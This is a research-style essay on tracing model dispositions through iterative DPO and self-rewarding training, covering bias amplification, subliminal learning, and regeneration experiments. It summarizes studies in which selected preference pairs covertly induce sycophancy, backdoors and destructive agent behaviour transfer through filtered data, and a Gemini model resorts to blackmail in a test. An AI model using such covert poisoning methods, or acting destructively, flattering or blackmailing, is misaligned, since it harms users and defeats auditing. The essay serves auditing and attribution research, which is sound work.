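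The uncorrected labels had a strong length bias, with chosen responses averaging 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues subtracted $\alpha$ times the response length from the reward and searched for the $\alpha$ that brought the average difference closest to zero. This changed the difference to −21 characters.

After one round without other data, responses averaged 2,570 characters with no correction, 2,109 with the chosen $\alpha$ and 876 with twice that value. The length-corrected win rates were 13.3%, 18.9% and 14.4%, so doubling $\alpha$ lost most of the benefit. Training also included pairs from the first DPO dataset to keep the model from relying only on its own labels. Of the proportions tested, an even mix worked best. Even so, performance did not improve continuously beyond three iterations.

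Both remedies affect attribution. The value of $\alpha$ depends on all the responses in a round, so changing one response can alter other pairs' labels. Reusing original pairs means that attribution has to account for several occurrences of each one.

### Why a shared starting point can favour some traits

Research on cultural evolution offers one theory of how small effects grow. In iterated learning, each learner studies data from the previous learner and produces data for the next. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues treat successive language models as Bayesian learners that all begin with the same prior, the initial probabilities of different hypotheses. Each learner updates the prior on its predecessor's data, picks the most probable hypothesis and uses it to write new data. A selection step can rule out hypotheses that fail at a task, much as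 a judge filters responses.

They prove that after enough generations the learners settle on a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that selection allows, so a small initial preference can become dominant. They extend the theory to suggest, without proving it, that iterative DPO may be at particular risk, because DPO already tends to amplify preferences in the pretrained model.

Starting every learner from the same prior resembles restarted training, in which the Chicago experiments found little growth. That finding is compatible with the theory, because a planted trait is not part of the initial model's prior. The theory predicts that biases already in the initial model will grow and displace a planted trait, unless the seed data start the chain near a different peak.

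The prediction also depends on each learner picking the most probable hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish showed that if learners instead sample hypotheses in proportion to their probability, the chain converges to the prior. If a hypothesis has a prior probability of 60%, then 60% of learners end up holding it, rather than all of them.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested iterated learning with two 7-billion-parameter models over ten generations of supervised fine-tuning. Each generation restarted from the base model and trained on 50,000 passages from its predecessor. They measured how closely sentences with similar meanings resembled each other in form. With natural seed text, this measure rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. With artificially regular seed text, it went from 0.52 to 0.54 and then to 0.33. The two very different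 seeds led to almost the same final value, so their influence on this measure had largely faded. Only selecting passages for quality sustained the measure, but discarding the same share at random did not.

### When feedback stays bounded

A more general result gives a limit on growth. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider a dataset that gains $m$ new human-labelled examples and $k$ model-labelled ones each round, with a new model trained on everything so far. They assume that the model's outputs exceed the bias of its training data by at most $\delta$, whatever those data are. The total increase over the human level then never exceeds

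$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

To derive the formula, suppose the human data have bias $b_0$, the dataset settles at $b$, and the model's outputs have bias $b+\delta$. New data leave the dataset's bias unchanged if $(m+k)\,b=m\,b_0+k\,(b+\delta)$. Solving for $b+\delta-b_0$ gives the limit. If a fifth of the new data are human, bias can grow to at most five times $\delta$, and if none are, it can grow without limit.

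The size of $\delta$ depends on how the model produces its labels. If two thirds of similar-looking photographs show nurses and one third show doctors, a classifier that always gives the more likely answer labels them all as nurses, while one that samples its answers keeps the original proportions.

In the experiments, an image classifier whose initial data was half dogs predicted dogs only 0.8 percentage points more often after 90 rounds, even when the model had labelled 80% of the added data. Gender labels were much less stable. In a set of activities where 70% of the people were labelled female, the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time, so $\delta$ was already about 20 points. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 97% of the time. With GPT-2, the number of quotation marks per response rose over 13 rounds from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search,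 which looks for the most probable text.

Iterative DPO resembles the unstable cases because its selection step is meant to choose responses that differ from what the model usually writes. In the earlier flattery example, picking from four samples raised the share of flattering responses from 5% to 19% before any training. Replaying pairs from outside the loop, as DICE does, partly counteracts this. But the bound covers imitation of labelled data, so it gives no guarantee for DPO.

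### Does dependence on the initial model disappear?

By contrast, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove a bound for self-rewarding training in which a term for the initial model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. This seems to suggest that the initial model's influence fades. In their setting, the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model, $r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, rather than a judgment the model writes, and each round resets the reference.

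The theorem concerns how confident the model is in its own most likely answer. Their measure of initial difficulty, $\kappa_0$, is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of that answer. It can be huge for long responses. If the likeliest response has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is about 1 in 38,000. After $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each, the share of prompts on which the model gives its own top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most of the order of

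$$\frac{S+D_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}},\qquad S=c^{-1/2},\qquad D_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+(nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

where $\delta$ is now a chosen tolerance, $c$ is the lowest probability of a top answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest log-probability gap between a top answer and its closest rival. Only $D_T$ decays as the number of rounds grows.

Even as a result about confidence, this is weaker than it sounds, because adding rounds can at most halve the sum $S+D_T$. The definition of $c$ includes the initial model, so $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$, and the decaying term is therefore never larger than the permanent one. A poor initial model can still make the bound large through its effect on $c$.

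More important for attribution, the top answer need not be correct or harmless, and the exact update never changes which answer is on top. Putting the reward into the DPO solution from the first section gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta},\qquad \pi_T(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)^{(1+1/\beta)^T}$$

Raising every probability to the same power makes the distribution sharper but keeps the order of the answers. Suppose the initial model gives one answer 51% and another 49%. With $\beta=0.1$, the power is 11 after one round and 121 after two, so the first answer rises to 61% and then to 99%. If an early training example had reversed these initial probabilities, the second answer would have reached 99% instead.

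The log odds between any two answers grow by the same factor of 11 per round, and so does an early example's effect on them. Where one answer already leads clearly, an early example barely changes the final probabilities, because the model ends up nearly certain of that answer with or without the example. Where two answers are nearly tied, one early example can decide which the model ends up preferring. The theorem's bound is also loosest for these prompts, because it grows as $\gamma$ shrinks.

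The exact update does not stop a model whose most likely answer is biased from amplifying that bias, although Fu, Wang and colleagues describe their result as a safeguard against such amplification. With finite data, sampling errors could change which answer wins, but nothing in the reward favours a better one. The initial model's lack of confidence fades over the rounds, but its ranking of the answers still determines the result.

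### What separates growth from fading

Starting each round from the previous round's weights helps an effect grow because each round can add to what earlier rounds left. After a restart, the new data have to recreate the whole effect before they can add to it. But if nothing keeps reinforcing the effect, continuing from the previous weights only preserves it, as the document experiment without restarts shows.

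The source of that push determines whether an early example's influence grows with the trait. In the Chicago experiments, the seed pairs created the gap between models, and that gap set the direction of every later cycle, so the seed pairs' influence grew with the trait. When a fixed reward model favours lists, it sets the direction, and the model being trained would learn to write lists even without a particular first-round pair. That pair might only make it learn sooner. Self-rewarding training can behave like either case, depending on whether the early data changed the judge. In the frozen-judge experiment, bad labels from one round did much less lasting damage when the original judge produced the later labels.

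For an effect to grow, the behaviour must also have room to become more common. In the toy model of effusive answers, the effect of an early nudge shrank once effusive answers were common. If training with a fixed judge eventually turns every answer into a list, a first-round pair that favoured lists could have a large influence after two rounds and almost none after ten.

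## Can a disposition be traced back to the original human data?

A developer who notices an unwanted trait has to trace it back to its source, whereas the experiments in the last section planted a trait and followed it forwards. Suppose a model flatters its users after four rounds of self-rewarding training. Apart from the pretraining text, people contributed only the seed data, the pool of prompts and the instructions the model follows when judging responses. Let $M_0$ be the model after supervised fine-tuning on the seed data, and $M_1$ to $M_4$ the models after each round of DPO.

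### Following the chain backwards

A sensible first step is to measure flattery in all five models. As an invented example, it might appear in 4%, 5%, 9%, 22% and 41% of replies. The fourth round then accounts for 19 of the 37 percentage points of growth. The pairs from that round are saved, so the developer can rank them with a within-round method, relabel the highest-ranked ones and repeat the round from $M_3$. If flattery then comes out below 41%, those pairs as a group helped to cause the last 19 points. The developer can't learn from this test why $M_3$ was already at 22%.

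The log records that $M_3$ wrote and labelled the fourth-round pairs, but not whether the flattering winners came mainly from its writing or from its judging. A test that requires no training can distinguish the two. $M_0$ and $M_3$ each answer the fourth-round prompts, and each judges both sets of responses. The table gives the number of pairs in which a flattering response beats a plain one. The counts are again invented.

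| | Judged by $M_0$ | Judged by $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Written by $M_0$ | 300 | 500 |
| Written by $M_3$ | 900 | 1,500 |

Here the newer writer triples the count whichever model judges, while the newer judge raises it by two thirds.

To find out which data shaped $M_3$, the developer can score the third-round pairs against a new target. Instead of flattery in general, the target is $M_3$'s tendency to write the responses that mattered in the fourth round:

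$$f_3(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the estimated contribution of response $y_i$ to flattery in $M_4$. The judgments need a similar term, and influence that passes directly through the weights has to be added. Repeating this for each round leads back to the seed data. It amounts to RL-IF's backward pass with the sampling term, so it depends in the same way on whatever responses the run happened to record, and its errors build up over five stages of training.

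Even an exact calculation could fail to single out any example as the cause. If 3,200 seed examples contributed equally, each would account for about 0.03% of the effect.

### Why searching for similar text can fail

Searching the seed data for flattery works if some of the seed answers openly flatter. It can miss other causes, such as a line in the judge's instructions that rewards an encouraging tone, or seed data that teaches flattery without containing any.

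The best evidence for this uses DPO. Aden-Ali and colleagues developed a way of selecting preference pairs called Logit-Linear Selection. It scores a pair by how much a system prompt $s$, such as an instruction always to agree with the user, increases a model's preference for the chosen response:

$$w=\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x,s)}{p(y_l\mid x,s)}-\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p(y_l\mid x)}$$

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to select 25,000 of 740,000 public preference pairs in this way, and truncated every response to 20 tokens. According to Aden-Ali and colleagues, pairs selected like this look unrelated to the prompt. Yet five models, four of which had no part in the selection, became more sycophantic after DPO on the selected pairs than after DPO on random pairs.

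Since the researchers selected the pairs on purpose, we can't infer from the result how often ordinary data have this effect. But self-rewarding training could produce a similar selection by accident. The implicit DPO reward that Chen, Liu and colleagues used for labelling has the same form as $w$, with the trained model in place of the prompted one and the reference model in place of the unprompted one. A slightly flattering model that labels pairs with this reward might therefore favour responses that teach flattery, even on prompts about arithmetic. This is an inference from the two formulas, and nobody seems to have tested it.

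Hu, Koyejo and Potts also offer an alternative to searching the text, a method called SALVE that looks for a system prompt that makes the unmodified model fit the data as well as possible. It first optimizes a prompt made of arbitrary vectors, then has the model put that prompt into words, and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. For almost all the models, at least one of three attempts on the selected pairs gave a prompt from which an auditor could usually guess the trait. Random pairs almost always gave generic prompts. The quality varied, and one prompt recovered from the sycophancy data was merely about being a playful friend.

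In the flattery case, a developer could run SALVE separately on the seed data and on each round's pairs. The earliest dataset that yields a flattering prompt would be a reasonable place to start looking. SALVE describes what a model learns from a whole dataset, so it wouldn't identify the examples responsible.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Logit-Linear Selection is related to subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's output on an unrelated subject. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. In their main experiments, a teacher model that favoured a particular animal continued sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out badly formatted answers and fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the rest. The student then tended to name the teacher's animal as its favourite. Language models that inspected the number data could not identify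 that animal. Code and written reasoning could also transmit traits.

Cloud and colleagues also explained why this should happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified version for squared error goes as follows. Let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount $\delta$, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on the number prompts with respect to its weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about $J\delta$. A training step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's outputs moves the student by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, and

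$$\delta\cdot\eta J^{\top}J\delta=\eta\,\|J\delta\|^2\ge 0$$

So the student never moves away from the teacher overall, whatever the prompts are about. Because the trait is part of $\delta$, the student can acquire it along with the rest of $\delta$. If the student starts from different weights, its $J$ is different and this guarantee no longer holds.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait survives repeated transfer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that named the owl as an answer, then had this teacher generate 30,000 continuations of number sequences. They kept only the answers made up of digits and punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. Each copy then generated the numbers for training the next, for ten generations.

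When asked to choose an animal, the teachers always mentioned owls, while the original model never did in 300 answers. Averaged over three chains, the share of answers mentioning owls fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, a relative loss of about 10% per generation after the first. Vo and colleagues picked two of the three teachers because many of their answers passed the filter, so the rate of decay may not be typical.

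Every generation restarted from the original weights, so the trait could pass from one to the next only through the numbers. The 90 examples therefore had a clear recollection effect on the tenth generation but no replay effect. A search of the tenth generation's training data would have found nothing about owls.

A behavioural test could also have missed the trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but on every prompt their activations were still shifted in the direction of the owl-loving teachers. They then added a tenth-generation model's shift to the original model's activations, and the original model began to mention owls without the system prompt. In the flattery case, a low score for $M_1$ therefore doesn't rule out the seed data as the source.

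#### Does the shared base matter?

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared starting point isn't necessary but helps a great deal when students learn from numbers. They used Pythia models with 160 million parameters and varied what teacher and student had in common. The middle column below gives the share of students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. The last column gives the median increase in the probability of naming the animal among those students.

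| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

However, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage when the students wrote the text themselves and learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities.

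$M_0$ to $M_4$ share a pretrained base and most of their later training, so they are about as closely related as a teacher and student can be. But a shared base isn't enough to make a trait grow. As the last section explained, a biased judge or rejected responses from an older model must also push training toward the trait.

Tang and colleagues also tested what carries the trait by replacing the numbers in the data with random draws that matched only how often the teacher began an answer with each number. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four larger OLMo models. Where such frequencies carry the trait, the signal is spread across the whole dataset, so it makes little sense to look for a single responsible example.

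In another experiment, they gave teachers a preference by training them on synthetic documents. Moving the relevant statements from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers about equally biased but greatly reduced how much of the preference passed to their students. Two versions of $M_1$ with the same flattery score could therefore pass on different amounts of flattery to the next model.

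The effect extends beyond favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned capabilities and backdoors also transfer. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to delete things, had it carry out safe tasks, and discarded every record that matched any of 25 deletion-related patterns. Students trained on the rest chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% before training.

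### Why one regenerated run is not enough

The 35.5% is an average over three training runs of the same recipe, which ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. Since runs can differ by 51 points even when the recipe is unchanged, a 20-point change after removing an example would be very weak evidence that the example mattered.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, respond to this problem by changing the question. Training on a dataset $D$ with random initialization and data order gives a distribution $P_D$ of outcomes. The influence of an example $z$ is then a difference between two distributions:

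$$\text{DistInf}(z)=\Delta\big(P_D,\;P_{D\setminus z}\big)$$

The measure $\Delta$ can be the difference in means, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Suppose every run with a certain seed source gives 30% flattery, while without it half the runs give 5% and half give 55%. The mean is 30% in both cases, so the mean influence is zero, but the Wasserstein distance is 25 points. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression task. Removing one data point changed the average prediction most, while removing another barely changed the average but made the predictions much less certain.

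They also defend leave-one-out tests against the charge that influence functions can't predict them. In their view such tests are noisy rather than broken.

Their experiments used fixed datasets. For iterative DPO, the distribution also has to cover the random sampling of responses and judgments in every round. The difference in means then equals the recollection effect with its sign reversed. The other measures matter too, because if early chance events decide whether a run drifts towards flattery, a seed source might mainly affect how often runs drift that way.

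### Changing one ingredient and regenerating

A disposition usually can't be traced to single examples, but a developer can test whether it depends on a whole ingredient of the pipeline. This means changing that ingredient, regenerating all later rounds, and comparing the result with the original across several random seeds.

| Suspect | Change | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| One source of seed data | replace its answers with neutral ones | questions and number of examples |
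| Judge's instructions | rewrite or delete one criterion | the model that judges |
| Changes in the judge | use $M_0$ as the judge in every round | the instructions |
| Prompt pool | replace requests for personal feedback with other prompts | number of prompts |
| Carried-over weights | restart every round from $M_0$ | prompts, judge and training per round |

The table suggests replacing seed answers instead of deleting them because deletion can be misleading. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* describes experiments with two traits of Gemini models, refusing to believe that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the open Olmo project. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but neither appeared with the original Olmo responses.

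They then looked for the prompts responsible. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date. Using Olmo responses for only those prompts removed the trait, and using Gemini responses for only those prompts produced it. Dropping the prompts from the Gemini version had almost no effect. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 role-play prompts. They suspect that the remaining Gemini responses compensate for the missing ones. If so, a deletion test would have missed data that were sufficient to cause the trait.

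Google DeepMind reads the results as evidence against subliminal learning, because teacher and student had different initial weights. Tang and colleagues' results weaken that argument, though the importance of date and role-play prompts still suggests that the content mattered.

Dang and colleagues used a similar replacement as a control. They trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but replaced each destructive action with a reversible one. The equivalent in the flattery case would be neutral answers to the same seed questions.

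Restarting from $M_0$ can show that a trait's growth depends on carried-over weights, as in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, but not which data moved those weights toward the trait.

### How many runs does this take?

The number of runs needed depends on the standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs of the same recipe and the smallest difference $d$ worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, each of two groups needs about $16\,(\sigma/d)^2$ runs. The following figures include a slight correction for small groups.

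| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per group to detect 20 points | Runs per group to detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 | 6 |
| 10 points | 6 | 17 |
| 25 points | 26 | 100 |

The three runs by Dang and colleagues give an estimated standard deviation of about 26 points, which would put their recipe in the last row. This estimate is very rough, and the true value could plausibly be half as large or several times larger, so a pilot with more runs is worth the computation. Asking each model more test questions doesn't help much, because the measurement error with 500 questions is only about two points.

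By the same formula, detecting the effect of a single example is impractical. If one pair changed flattery by 0.1 points and the standard deviation were 5 points, it would take about 40,000 runs per group.

Testing several changes together takes fewer runs than testing them one at a time. For example, four changes (neutral answers for one seed source, a frozen judge, a different prompt pool and restarted weights) can be combined in 16 ways. Running each combination with three random seeds takes 48 runs, or 192 rounds of DPO, and each change is present in 24 of those runs. If the standard deviation is 10 points, this design can detect an average effect of about 8 points for each change. Testing the changes separately with the same precision would take five groups of 24 runs, or 120 in total.

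The design measures interactions between the changes less precisely. For example, the developer may want to know whether the seed source matters more when the model judges itself. That is a difference between two differences, and measuring it as precisely as the effect of a single change takes four times as many runs.

The seed comparison needs a newly trained $M_0$ for every run, because amplified traits in the Chicago experiments often failed to recur with a retrained seed model. Training only three versions of $M_0$ on each seed dataset and using each for eight combinations would save computation. It would also make the comparisons of judges, prompts and restarts more precise, because differences between the starting models cancel out. But it would leave only three independent models for each dataset in the seed comparison.

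### What have studies of training stages separated?

Published studies have mostly compared whole stages of training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models took on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. They saved checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning and then during preference optimization, including DPO.

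Fine-tuning set the models' positions early. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, and most of that change came in the first tenth of training. The same model trained instead on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, became 15 points more supportive of immigration and hardly more neutral. These shifts matched the positions in the data, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. The comparison amounts to a swap of seed sources and is quite convincing evidence that the disposition came from the dataset.

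DPO on standard preference data then changed the positions by at most 13 points on the three topics with published figures. Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the chosen and rejected responses expressed similar values. They generated pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it, and DPO on these pairs raised support for immigration by 53 points. So DPO can change values, and the small effect came from the data. Bhatia and colleagues did not separate the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning.

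A single sequence of stages can't show how much each stage contributed to the final result. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind RL-IF, varied the stages independently in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They built training sets from survey questions on which two demographic groups disagree, with one group supplying from 0% to 100% of the answers in steps of ten percentage points. They trained a Llama model on one mixture in the first stage and another in the last, for all 121 combinations, along five training paths.

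A second round of supervised fine-tuning could undo the first, and a roughly balanced mixture of opposing answers brought every model back to neutral. By contrast, after DPO on a balanced mixture, the models stayed close to their initial preference, and strongly biased models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. If this carries over to iterative DPO, a bias from the seed data could survive several rounds even with an impartial judge. But these experiments used fixed DPO data and measured choices between survey answers rather than a habit like flattery.

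Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared released Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two were very similar on most safety measures. The researchers limit the claim to Gemini, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. Their later swap experiments traced different traits to different sources. Date confusion and blackmail depended on which model wrote the responses, while expressions of negative emotion depended on the prompts and hardly at all on the responding model.

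These studies can attribute a trait to supervised fine-tuning even when it began elsewhere, such as in the reinforcement learning of an earlier model that wrote the fine-tuning responses. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents such a case. OpenAI's models were mentioning goblins and gremlins increasingly often. Answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere.

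OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit spread to answers without that personality, and the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples of it. Those examples were probably a product of the earlier reward, though someone looking only at GPT-5.5 might have blamed them for the habit. In the flattery case, the judge's instructions could be the original cause, as the reward probably was here.

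OpenAI did not report a training run that changed only this reward, so the evidence that it was the cause is strong but indirect. A distinctive word also made the search much easier than it would be for flattery.

### Which records does this need?

OpenAI could carry out the goblin investigation because it still had training outputs and could see how the reward scored them. Regeneration experiments on iterative DPO require a little more than those outputs and scores.

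| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Weights at the end of every round | repeat a round or branch off from it |
| All sampled responses, including discarded ones | have another judge choose, estimate the sampling effect |
| Full judge outputs, with the judge's version and instructions | find labels that another judge would reverse |
| Source of every seed example and prompt | replace one source |
| Random seeds, data order, settings and software versions | repeat the original run, recompute single steps |

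Developers have little reason to discard the responses and judgments, because they take up little storage. Four rounds with 20,000 prompts and four responses per prompt produce 320,000 responses. At 500 tokens per response and about four bytes per token, the responses take up 0.64 gigabytes. Three 100-word judgments per response add about 0.6 gigabytes. The total is less than a tenth of the 14 gigabytes needed to store one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model.
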